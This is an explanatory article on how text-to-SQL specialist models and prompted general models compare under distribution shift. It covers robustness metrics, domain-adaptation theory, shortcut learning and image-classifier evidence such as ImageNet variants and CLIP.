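# Benchmark accuracy and robustness to distribution shift: trained specialist models compared with prompted general models

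## The two kinds of model and the ways to measure robustness

Robustness to distribution shift is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps its accuracy on data unlike the data used to train or select it. Suppose a hospital wants its staff to be able to query a database in plain English, a task called text-to-SQL after SQL, the language used to query relational databases. The hospital could use a parser trained on thousands of questions paired with correct queries, which scores 85% on the usual benchmark, or a broadly trained language model given written instructions for the task, which scores 76%. The hospital's database is new to both models, so the hospital needs to know how much of the parser's nine-point lead, if any, will remain on its own tables.

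The parser is a *specialist model*, meaning its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) were trained on examples of the one task in the test. A *prompted general model* is instead trained broadly and receives the task through instructions or examples in its input, with no change to its weights. The prompt may contain instructions alone (*zero-shot* prompting) or a few solved examples (*in-context learning*). *Fine-tuning* is further training of a pretrained model on examples of a task.

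Trained specialists and general models were easy to tell apart in 2018. Specialists such as SQLNet and TypeSQL were small networks that filled the slots of a fixed query outline, and *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) found that this outline left them unable to write nested queries. Some later specialists are general models that have been fine-tuned. Picard, the leading parser when *Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was published, was the general text model T5-3B, fine-tuned on SQL examples and combined with a program that blocks invalid SQL as the model writes. *SQLoom* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small general model, in under 11 GPU-hours and raised its score on Spider's development questions from 62.9% zero-shot to 88.7%. The same network can therefore be tested as a prompted general model before fine-tuning and as a trained specialist afterward.

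Researchers differ on which models count as specialized. *Reliable Text-to-SQL in Resource-Constrained Settings with Small LLMs via Iterative Retry Workflows* (2026) sorts models into base, instruction-tuned, code, chat and SQL-specialized groups, and places the CodeS family in the code group and, after fine-tuning, in the SQL-specialized group too. *Evaluating LLMs in Database Scenarios* (2026) lists DeepSeek-Coder, a model for program code in general, as specialized. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) instead treats code models as models to prompt, and at 32 billion parameters they reach about 55% zero-shot on BIRD, a benchmark with larger and messier databases than Spider's. Under the definitions above, a code model counts as general unless someone has trained it on pairs of questions and queries. Some models are hard to classify this way because companies seldom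 publish what they trained them on. For example, Google's Gemini-SQL2 led the BIRD leaderboard with 80.04%, according to The Decoder, which noted that no paper accompanied the result.

Specialist models also differ in the range of databases they are meant to handle. Soni, Chourasia and colleagues (2026), in *Schema on the Inside*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to store the schema of one cricket-statistics service (its tables, columns and the links between them) in its weights, which cut the input from about 17,000 tokens to under 100. They would presumably have to retrain it for a different database. The hospital's candidate instead takes the schema as part of its input, so it can at least attempt questions about a database it wasn't trained on.

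The specialist does not always start with a lead like the parser's nine points at the hospital, and it can start behind. Fu and colleagues' model beats the best zero-shot general model in their comparison by 13.4 points, but it beats the best GPT-4 agent by only 1.7. An agent is a general model inside a program that lets it plan, run or revise queries before it answers. In *LuthorSQL* (Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2026), a newer general model, Claude Opus 5.5, was allowed up to eight trial queries per question and answered 80.2% of 348 BIRD questions correctly, against 63.2% for the paper's own 7-billion-parameter specialist. That specialist is fast but not especially accurate. It scores 59.4% on BIRD's development questions, about three points below the model it builds on. A stronger specialist would have narrowed the gap, though 17 points is a lot to make up.

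### Text-to-SQL and its two scores

Shi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Employing Large Language Models for Text-to-SQL Tasks*, illustrate the task with a single table, `cities`, which has three columns: `city_name`, `population` and `country`. A user asks which cities in the United States have more than a million inhabitants. The model receives the question and the schema, and should produce:

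```
SELECT city_name FROM cities
WHERE population > 1000000 AND country = 'United States'
```

The database then runs the query and returns the names. Most real schemas have several tables, and much of the difficulty is in finding the right ones and connecting them. For instance, to count the concerts at each stadium, a query has to match the stadium numbers in a table of concerts with those in a table of stadiums, then group the rows and count them.

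*Execution accuracy* is the share of generated queries that return the same result as the reference query, which a human annotator wrote. *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes the procedure for BIRD, in which both queries run on the same database, each result is turned into an unordered set of rows, and the prediction is accepted only if the sets are identical. This method can accept incorrect queries. For example, if the `cities` table contains only American cities, a query for American cities that omits the country condition still returns the right names and passes. A stricter variant, test-suite accuracy, runs both queries on several generated databases to catch such coincidences.

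*Exact set match* compares the text of the two queries clause by clause. It treats each clause as a set, so the order of columns after `SELECT` doesn't matter, and it ignores values such as one million. It rejects some correct queries, such as one with `population >= 1000001`, which means the same thing for whole numbers but uses a different operator. It also accepts some wrong queries, such as one with `population > 5`, where only the value differs.

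The choice of score can bias a comparison between the two kinds of model. Spider's annotators agreed on one query pattern wherever several equivalent ones would do. A specialist learns these patterns from the training examples. If a general model writes an equivalent query in another form, the query counts as wrong under exact set match but correct under execution accuracy. Execution accuracy is therefore the fairer basis for comparison, even though some incorrect queries pass.

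### The Spider benchmark

Spider contains 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries over 200 databases from 138 subject domains. Eleven students wrote and reviewed the material in about 1,000 hours. Yu and colleagues put all questions about one database on the same side of the split, so the test contains only databases that are absent from training. Most earlier collections used a single database throughout, and the same queries often appeared in training and test under different wordings, so a model could score well by recognizing which stored template to use.

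Yu and colleagues measured how much the stricter split lowers accuracy. When they shuffled questions at random, so that training and test shared databases, TypeSQL reached 33.0% exact matching and SQLNet 18.3%. When they kept the databases separate, TypeSQL fell to 8.2% and SQLNet to 12.4%. TypeSQL uses column names as a cue to the type of each phrase in the question, which apparently helped a great deal with familiar columns and very little with new ones. The result shows that a shift can reverse the ranking of two systems, but both are specialists, so it is not evidence for or against general models.

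*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) defines in-distribution (ID) accuracy as accuracy on held-out test data from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy as accuracy on data from a different one. Most robustness studies count Spider's development set as in-distribution, although every database in it is new to the model. Its questions share a style with the training questions, because the same group of students wrote both under the same rules: no vague questions, no questions that need knowledge from outside the database, and column names in plain words, so that `stu_id` became "student id". The students could also see the schema as they wrote. Chang and colleagues point out that words in Spider's questions often match the column names closely, which lets a model rely on matching words.

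A high Spider score is therefore evidence that a model can handle new databases that follow familiar conventions. Those conventions don't hold in a hospital where columns have names like `adm_dt` and the nurses asking questions have never seen the schema. BIRD also uses separate databases for its training and development questions, and it has its own conventions. For example, each question comes with an expert-written hint that ordinary users would not supply.

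### Kinds of shift

The data a model receives after benchmarking can differ from the benchmark in several ways. All but the last two examples below continue to use the table of cities.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | The user asks for "American cities with seven-figure populations" |
| Schema | `population` becomes `pop_tot`, or countries move to a table of their own |
| Query structure | The user asks which cities are larger than the average for their country, which calls for a nested query |
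| Subject domain | The database holds telescope observations or tumour samples |
| Time | The database contains tables and records from after the model's training |

A *perturbation test* edits existing items to change one of these at a time. Chang and colleagues, for example, renamed a column from `winner_name` to `champ_name` and left the question alone. This isolates the cause of any change in accuracy and allows each item to be compared before and after the edit, but it only covers changes that somebody thought to test. A test set from a new source is closer to what the hospital faces, but its wording, schema and domain all change together, so a fall in accuracy is hard to trace to any one of them.

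Distribution shift can occur over time without any visible change in the task. In one of Miller and colleagues' tests, the training data are satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and the shifted test data come from 2016 to 2018. Recent test data are also useful for evaluating general models, because text from after the end of training cannot have been in the training data. Memon and colleagues wrote 227 questions over eight databases from July to October 2026 for that purpose. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 97.4% of them correctly and LuthorSQL 63.9%.

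Both figures are higher than the same systems' scores on the 348 BIRD questions, the general model's by 17 points. Memon and colleagues say the new questions are easier than BIRD's, so the higher scores are not evidence that unfamiliar databases help. The questions changed in difficulty as well as date, and this happens often enough that measures of robustness need to account for it.

### Measures of robustness

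Write ID(f) for the accuracy of model f on the original test set and OOD(f) for its accuracy on the shifted one. The simplest measure is OOD accuracy itself:

OOD(f) = correct answers on the shifted test set ÷ all items in the shifted test set

The next is the accuracy drop:

drop(f) = ID(f) − OOD(f)

On a perturbation test, where every edited item has an original, one can also follow individual items. Chang and colleagues' *relative robustness accuracy* is the share of previously correct items that stay correct:

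R(f) = items correct both before and after the edit ÷ items correct before the edit

R detects changes in individual answers that can cancel out in the totals. If a model loses ten items and gains ten others, its drop is zero even though its answers have become unstable. R does not apply to a test on entirely new databases, because such a test has no pairs of items.

The fourth measure comes from work on image recognition. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, start from two imaginary models. One goes from 80% to 75% under a shift, the other from 90% to 76%. The second is still the more accurate, but it has lost far more, and a good part of its accuracy after the shift is simply what one would expect of a model that began so high. They therefore ask how a model does against expectation. Across many ordinary models,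 accuracy after a shift tends to follow accuracy before it along a regular trend. Call β(x) the shifted accuracy that this trend predicts for a model with original accuracy x. *Effective robustness* is the surplus over the prediction:

ρ(f) = OOD(f) − β(ID(f))

A model on the trend has ρ = 0. If the shifted test set is merely harder, or easier, the ordinary models show it too, and the trend line moves with them. That is the advantage over the plain drop. (Taori and colleagues also use the term "relative robustness", but for the gain in shifted accuracy that a technique brings to a given model, which has nothing to do with Chang and colleagues' R.)

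In this example with invented numbers, the hospital's two candidates are Model S, the specialist, and Model P, the prompted general model. Model S scores 85% on the benchmark and 70% on a shifted test set, and Model P scores 76% and 68%. The baseline trend is β(x) = 0.9x − 8, in percentage points.

| | Model S | Model P |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 85 | 76 |
| OOD accuracy | 70 | 68 |
| Accuracy drop | 15 | 8 |
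| OOD accuracy on the baseline trend | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| Effective robustness | 1.5 | 7.6 |

Model S has the higher OOD accuracy, but Model P has the smaller drop and the higher effective robustness. The table omits relative robustness accuracy (R) because it cannot be calculated from the totals alone. If the shifted set consists of edited versions of 100 original items, S could have correctly answered the edited versions of anywhere from 55 to 70 of the 85 items it originally got right, which puts its R between 65% and 82%. The range for P is 58% to 89%, so we cannot tell which model has the higher R without item-by-item results.

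The rankings in the table differ because each of the three comparisons scores models by OOD accuracy minus a different multiple, k, of ID accuracy. For plain OOD accuracy k is 0, for the drop it is 1, and for effective robustness with a straight baseline it is the slope of the line, here 0.9. Model S ranks higher only when k is below 2/9, or about 0.22. A larger k subtracts more for high ID accuracy, which favors Model P.

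The straight line is a simplification. It predicts 82% for a model that is perfect on the benchmark and a negative accuracy for a very bad one. Taori and colleagues fit their line after a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% and keeps every prediction between them. The fit also needs many models. Taori and colleagues used 78 image classifiers, while Chang and colleagues' main comparison of text-to-SQL parsers covers seven, few enough that changing one point can shift the line noticeably. This is a reason to treat any effective-robustness figure for text-to-SQL with some caution.

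Model P is more robust and loses less accuracy under the shift, but model S still gets two more questions in a hundred right afterwards. If the shifted test set resembles the hospital's own database, the hospital should therefore choose S. The robustness figures matter more for predicting performance in cases that nobody has tested. S's lead has already shrunk from nine points to two, and a harsher shift might erase it. A later general model that reached 85% on the benchmark and kept P's surplus of 7.6 points would score about 76% after the shift, six points above S, although the surplus might not survive the improvement.

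## What theory says about accuracy before and after a shift

The hospital can look up each candidate's benchmark score, but it can't measure accuracy on its own database until somebody writes test questions and correct queries for it. It would help to have a guarantee that a model with few errors on the benchmark also makes few errors elsewhere. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved one such guarantee for classifiers that answer yes or no. They call the distribution that supplies the training data the source and the distribution where the classifier has to work the target. For any classifier h in a class H of possible classifiers:

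target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ d + λ

Source error is the share of wrong answers on source data, so for the hospital it is 100% minus the benchmark score.

The divergence d measures how different the two domains are for classifiers in H. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and ½ d is the largest gap between those fractions over all pairs. If two classifiers disagree on 5% of source inputs and 60% of target inputs, ½ d is at least 55 percentage points. Only one of them can be right where they disagree, and the source data contain few cases that could show which.

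The joint error λ is the lowest total of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. It is large when the same input has different correct answers in the two domains. Suppose "How many patients do we have?" refers to registered people in the benchmark and to occupied beds at the hospital. If the input doesn't indicate which meaning applies, no single model can answer correctly in both places. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term concept shift for a change like this in the rule that connects inputs to answers, and covariate shift for a change in the inputs alone.

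The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. On target data, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. That disagreement rate differs between target and source by at most ½ d, and on source data it is at most the sum of the errors of h and h*. The source and target errors of h* add up to λ, so combining these inequalities gives the bound.

A low source error therefore guarantees little by itself. Training on more benchmark questions can reduce it but doesn't change the other two terms, and ½ d can be as large as 100 points, which allows any target error. The hospital could estimate a quantity closely related to d without writing any SQL, using Ben-David and colleagues' method of training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. This may exaggerate the danger, since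 words like "ward" would let the classifier identify the hospital's questions even if a parser could handle them well. Estimating λ requires correct answers for the hospital's questions, which the hospital doesn't have.

The bound also can't tell the hospital to prefer a model with a lower benchmark score. Both d and λ are the same for every classifier in H, so within H the bound ranks models by source error alone. (Text-to-SQL isn't a yes-or-no task, so the theorem applies to it only by analogy.)

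### Shortcut learning and underspecification

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than random guessing when the shapes' positions changed. It had learned to classify by position, although shape or the number of white pixels would also have separated the training pictures. A test with the same arrangement cannot show which of these rules a network uses.

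They also cite a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognize which hospital took each scan from signs such as a metal token in the image, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove this cue, and Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets contain many such cues.

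In text-to-SQL, an obvious candidate for a shortcut is matching words in the question to column names, which Spider's questions often allow. Consider two parsers with invented scores. The shortcut parser correctly answers 95% of questions that name the column literally ("What is the population of Lyon?") and 30% of the rest ("How many people live in Lyon?"). The semantic parser correctly answers 82% of both kinds. If a share p of the questions is literal, the shortcut parser scores 30 + 65p percent.

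| | Benchmark, 90% literal | 80% literal | Hospital, 40% literal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut parser | 88.5 | 82 | 56 |
| Semantic parser | 82 | 82 | 82 |

Only the mix of questions changes between the benchmark and the hospital, which *From Approximation to Emergence* calls a subpopulation shift. Each parser's accuracy on each kind of question stays the same, but the new mix turns the shortcut parser's 6.5-point lead into a 26-point deficit. A hospital could estimate its own mix by collecting a hundred real questions and counting how many use the column names. If more than 80% do, the shortcut parser is the better choice.

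The bound holds in this example but doesn't help, because it is loose and ranks the parsers in the wrong order. Suppose H contains only these two parsers, every question has a yes-or-no answer, and the parsers make their mistakes independently within each kind of question. They then disagree on about 25% of the benchmark's questions and 46% of the hospital's, so the divergence term is 21 points. The semantic parser has the lower combined error, with 18% on the benchmark and 18% at the hospital, so λ is 36 points. The resulting upper bounds on error at the hospital are 68% for the shortcut parser and 75% for the semantic parser, while their actual errors there are 44% and 18%.

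When 90% of the questions are literal, anyone choosing between these two parsers by benchmark score will choose the shortcut. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this kind of failure structural. Models trained in the same way should all have the same defect, because the wrong rule scores better on the training data. When 80% of the questions are literal, the two parsers score equally, so the benchmark can't be used to choose between them. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which model it returns then depends on something arbitrary, such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training.

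The simplest example is an epidemic. Early case counts show how fast infections are growing, which equals the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the length of an infection. A highly contagious short illness and a less contagious long one can fit the early counts identically, yet the forecasts of peak infections for the two differ by orders of magnitude.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in language models. They pretrained BERT, a text model, five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All hundred models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on a standard test. In the training data, sentences that share many words tend to follow from each other. The models' scores varied much more on tests that break this pattern, and standard accuracy was a poor predictor of those scores. Word overlap is similar to the literal-match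 cue, so two training runs of one text-to-SQL specialist could plausibly have the same Spider score but different accuracy at the hospital.

A parser can score high without the shortcut, though. One that answered 95% of literal questions and 82% of the rest would score 93.7% on the benchmark and 87.2% at the hospital, higher than the other two parsers in both places. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that training toward more trustworthy rules need not lower benchmark accuracy.

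### A Gaussian model of the linear trend

Models with equal ID accuracy can differ greatly in accuracy after a shift, so it is surprising that there is any regular trend from which to measure effective robustness. Miller and colleagues describe a simple mathematical model in which the trend is a straight line.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Inputs with label y form a round Gaussian cloud in n dimensions, with its center at yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ answers with the sign of θ·x. Let m = θ·μ/‖θ‖, the distance from the center of the positive cloud to the classifier's boundary. The classifier is right about a point unless the noise carries it across the boundary, so

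ID accuracy = Φ(m/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The shift moves the center to αμ + βΔ and changes the standard deviation to γσ. Here α, β and γ are fixed positive numbers and Δ is a random direction of length one. The distance to the boundary becomes αm + β(θ·Δ)/‖θ‖. Dividing by the new standard deviation and applying the inverse of Φ gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ)/‖θ‖

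Only the last term can differ between two classifiers with the same ID accuracy. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, so (θ·Δ)/‖θ‖ is typically around 1/√n. When n is large, the term nearly vanishes, and every classifier lies on one line with slope α/γ if both axes use the Φ⁻¹ (probit) scale. This scale is similar to the logit scale used by Taori and colleagues.

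Miller and colleagues use a slope of 0.7 in a simulation. With that slope, a classifier with 85% ID accuracy falls to about 77% after the shift, and one with 76% falls to about 69%. If the hospital's two candidates behaved like this, the specialist would keep about eight points of its nine-point lead. Every model would have effective robustness close to zero, so a model could improve its accuracy after the shift only by improving its ID accuracy.

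The result depends on assumptions that can easily fail. One is that Δ is independent of the classifier. The literal-match example violates this assumption because the hospital's questions differ from the benchmark's in exactly the feature the shortcut parser relies on. A researcher who looks for edits that break a known parser also violates it. Miller and colleagues point out that the relation between ID and OOD accuracy can be far from linear when an adversary chooses the direction based on the models being tested.

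If the pretraining data contain information about Δ, pretraining can break the independence and place a model above the line that models without pretraining follow. This is probably the most direct theoretical reason to expect effective robustness from a general model, but it applies only where the pretraining data cover the shift. A model pretrained on thousands of real schemas with names like `adm_dt` might be more accurate at the hospital as a result, and so might a specialist built on it.

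The line also depends on the shape of the clouds. If they are stretched more in some directions than in others, and the shift adds equal noise in every direction, two classifiers with the same ID accuracy can lose different amounts of accuracy because they rely on different directions. If the shift instead scales each cloud by the same factor in every direction, the line still holds. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but nearest-neighbor and random-feature classifiers followed the same line in the simulation.

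### How fine-tuning can distort pretrained features

A specialist that starts from a general model might not keep the general model's robustness. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) give a reason for this in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They compare full fine-tuning, which changes all of a network's weights, with *linear probing*, which freezes the network and trains only a final layer, the head.

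Their mathematical version has two linear layers. A matrix B turns the input x into features Bx, and a head v combines the features into a prediction v·Bx. On a training example with correct answer y, fine-tuning changes B by a multiple of

(y − v·Bx) × v xᵀ

Because of the factor xᵀ, fine-tuning changes features only along directions in the training data. For an input u perpendicular to every training input, xᵀu is zero, so each update leaves Bu at its pretrained value. Fine-tuning also fits the head to the changed features, but the model uses the same head for every input. On unfamiliar inputs, it therefore applies that head to features that still have their pretrained values.

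In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, suppose the correct answer is always x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has already produced the feature x₁ + x₂, so the ideal head multiplies by 1. Every training example has x₂ = 0. Linear probing learns a head of 1 and is correct on all inputs. Fine-tuning from a head of 0 increases both the head and the feature's weight on x₁ until their product is 1, with a head of about 0.79 and a weight of about 1.27. The training error is then zero, but the feature's weight on x₂ is still 1, so the model predicts about x₁ + 0.79x₂. If the head starts at 2 instead, it ends near 1.82, and the model predicts about x₁ + 1.82x₂.

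Neither more training examples with x₂ = 0 nor early stopping would help. Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the OOD error that holds throughout fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is more accurate than linear probing on ID data when the pretrained features are imperfect, because it can correct them where there are examples, whereas linear probing has to use them as they are. Their experiments on image classifiers mostly agree with the theory. Fine-tuning was on average about two points better on ID data and seven points worse under shift. It was more accurate under shift when the shifted data closely resembled the training data, or when the pretrained features were poorer.

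The argument is weaker for text-to-SQL than for image classifiers. Much of the distortion occurs because the head starts at random or at zero and must change a lot during training. Kumar and colleagues show that with perfect features and a head first trained by linear probing, full fine-tuning adds no OOD error. T5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B already have a trained output layer when SQL training begins, so their features may be distorted less than the theorem suggests. It is also unclear which questions count as perpendicular to Spider's in a deep nonlinear network.

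The comparison with linear probing doesn't settle the comparison with prompting either. Prompting leaves every feature intact, as linear probing does, but linear probing fits a head to thousands of labeled examples, and a zero-shot model has nothing equivalent.

### Prompted models and their own failures under shift

A prompted model is not necessarily more robust, even though its weights never change and it therefore can't distort its features or absorb shortcuts from the benchmark's training questions. Miller and colleagues reason similarly that a zero-shot image classifier should have no bias toward either test distribution because it was trained on neither.

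This holds for shortcuts that a model could learn only from the benchmark's training examples. But the prompt can also be fitted to the benchmark. Developers may keep whichever instructions score best on Spider's development questions, or include solved examples from Spider that reflect its conventions. The hospital would then be using a general model with a prompt partly specialized to Spider.

Pretraining can also teach shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues tested their five pretrained copies of BERT, before any fine-tuning, on sentences that measure whether a model prefers stereotyped completions. The copies differed only in their random seed, yet their overall scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard. This evidence concerns social stereotypes in an old, small model, not column names. But a general model could plausibly learn the literal-match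 habit from public code and tutorials, where column names tend to be plain words.

Most theory about in-context learning covers a much simpler task than SQL. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden linear rule, and the model must predict the output for a new input. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, studied a transformer with one simplified attention layer. After training on many such prompts, it predicted nearly as well as the best linear rule on new tasks. It tolerated several kinds of shift but failed when the input distribution changed, even after training on prompts with varied input distributions. Larger nonlinear transformers did better, especially when trained on varied input distributions.

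A formula in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) shows how this kind of failure arises. Recovering the hidden rule requires a correction for how widely the inputs spread in each direction, and a model pretrained on a single spread has the correction for that spread fixed in its weights. With one input dimension and L layers, the error after a shift is proportional to

s(1 − s)²ᴸ

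where s is the new variance divided by the old. At s = 1.5, each extra layer cuts the error to a quarter. At s = 3, each extra layer multiplies it by four. Depth helps with a mild shift and does harm under a severe one, at least for a model whose pretraining lacked variety.

Other results bound the error after a shift by how far the new data are from the pretraining data. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) derives a penalty for changed inputs that is proportional to a distance between the two input distributions. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) considers changed tasks, and its bound is the ID error multiplied by the largest factor by which any task has become more common. If one kind of query made up 0.1% of the pretraining tasks and makes up 10% of the hospital's, the factor is at least 100, and the bound is probably too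 loose to be useful. The same paper also finds that giving unusual tasks more weight in pretraining improves OOD performance but harms ID performance. General models therefore face a version of the trade-off that Kumar and colleagues found in fine-tuning.

Results are more encouraging for prompts with solved examples. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong and Zeng, 2026) analyzes an instruction unlike anything in pretraining. Under the paper's assumptions, the instruction's misleading effect stays fixed while each added example provides evidence about the intended task, so enough examples can outweigh that effect. The paper also examines tasks absent from pretraining. A model may still complete such a task as a series of familiar steps, such as choosing the tables, joining them and filtering the rows, but the errors from each step accumulate.

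None of this theory predicts what will happen at the hospital. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) still describes a general theory of in-context learning under shift as "elusive", and it too analyzes linear regression. Most of these guarantees also depend on the distance between the hospital's data and the training data. The hospital can compare its questions with Spider's public training questions, but it can't compare them with a general model's pretraining data if the developer has not published that data.

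## Image classifiers: benchmark accuracy against accuracy after a shift

Researchers can also study robustness by testing many models before and after a shift and looking for a pattern. They have done this most thoroughly with image classifiers, partly because hundreds of trained ones are available to download.

Miller and colleagues train many models on one dataset, varying the architecture, the settings and the amount of data, and test each model on an ID and an OOD test set. They then plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis, using the probit scale from their Gaussian model. If the points fall near a straight line, ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, and it is 1 when every point is exactly on the line.

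### Accuracy on the line

The method grew out of attempts to rebuild well-known test sets. Recht and colleagues collected a new test set, ImageNetV2, for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers were less accurate on the new photographs, but their accuracies on the two test sets were almost perfectly correlated.

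Taori and colleagues extended the comparison to 204 ImageNet models and to photographs and video frames from other sources. The fit was nearly perfect on ImageNetV2 (r² of 1.00), close on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes (0.95), and looser on a set of video frames whose categories match ImageNet's poorly (0.83). The survey included 86 models that used techniques meant to improve robustness, but most of these techniques gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, though this didn't always help. Two models trained on the same 300 million images were 1.1 points above the line and 0.2 points below it.

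Robustness to artificial edits, such as added noise or blur, predicted robustness on new photographs weakly or not at all. If the same is true of text-to-SQL, a model that does well on edited Spider questions could still do badly on the hospital's database.

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and found close linear fits for several other kinds of shift:

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
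|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small pictures in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, satellite images | Images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered objects | Changed lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| iWildCam, wildlife photographs, with pretraining | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, without pretraining | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

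Models trained on 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10 stayed on the line, so more examples of the same kind improved accuracy on both test sets without adding effective robustness.

With a line like this, the model with the higher benchmark score should also score higher after the shift. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309 for ImageNetV2 on the probit scale. A classifier with 85% on ImageNet should then score about 75% on ImageNetV2, and one with 76% should score about 64%, so a nine-point lead would grow to about 11 points.

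For some shifts, the two accuracies do not fall close to a line. In Camelyon17, models judge whether images of breast tissue from several hospitals show a tumor. Miller and colleagues' models with 95% ID accuracy scored between about 50%, the level of random guessing, and 95% on images from a new hospital. Differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue account for much of the shift. Adding ordinary Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor linear fit, with an R² of 0.44. When the noise varied in the same directions as the images, R² rose to 0.93, as the Gaussian model predicts.

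Pretrained models matter most for the hospital's choice. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned models pretrained on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW the results stayed on the ordinary line relating accuracy before the shift to accuracy after it. Pretraining raised both, by the amounts the line predicts. The researchers also applied ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 without further training, by restricting the answers to the classes the two datasets share. These zero-shot models fell on a different line, closer to equal accuracy on the two test sets. They still lost some accuracy, which suggests that the rebuilt test set is harder even for models with no bias toward the original.

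### CLIP and the choice of benchmark

CLIP is a family of models trained on about 400 million images paired with text. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a written description of each class and picks the closest match, so it can attempt ImageNet zero-shot, meaning without training on any of ImageNet's labeled photographs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested CLIP on the seven natural shifts in Taori and colleagues' survey. Zero-shot CLIP models had much higher effective robustness than standard ImageNet models and reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy after the shift by up to 75%.

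The best zero-shot model scored about 76% on ImageNet, the same as ResNet-101, an ordinary classifier. Radford and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training labels. This raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy over the seven shifts fell slightly, so the specialist's nine-point lead disappeared after the shift. The two ImageNet scores happen to be close to the benchmark scores of the hospital's two candidates.

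That average hides large differences between test sets. The linear classifier improved noticeably on ImageNetV2 but lost 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and sculptures, and 3.8 points on ObjectNet. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports the same contrast for a smaller CLIP model after fine-tuning on ImageNet:

| Test set | Zero-shot, % | Fine-tuned, % |
|---|---|---|
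| ImageNet | 68.4 | 81.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 48.3 | 45.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 65.6 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that an older classifier got wrong | 50.1 | 36.6 |

The fine-tuned model keeps about two-thirds of its 13-point lead on ImageNetV2, the rebuilt test set, but is 12 points behind the zero-shot model on ImageNet-R. Moving to a hospital database that followed Spider's conventions would be a shift more like ImageNetV2, while moving to one full of columns like `adm_dt` might be more like ImageNet-R. Combining the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models can reduce the trade-off. In the same comparison, a method called WiSE-FT did this and scored 82.5% on ImageNet, with a higher average on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R than either model alone.

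Radford and colleagues did not know whether CLIP's robustness came from zero-shot use or from its large and varied training data. They also found that CLIP recognized only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, fewer than a basic linear classifier that works on raw pixels. They searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images like MNIST's. They concluded that CLIP does little to fix poor generalization and instead relies on its training data containing images similar to most test images.

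ImageNet accuracy may be a misleading starting point for judging CLIP. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) point out in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that ImageNet is in-distribution only for models trained on it. CLIP's ImageNet score is comparatively low because the photographs are partly unfamiliar to it. The baseline uses that score to predict CLIP's accuracy after the shift, so the prediction is low and CLIP easily exceeds it.

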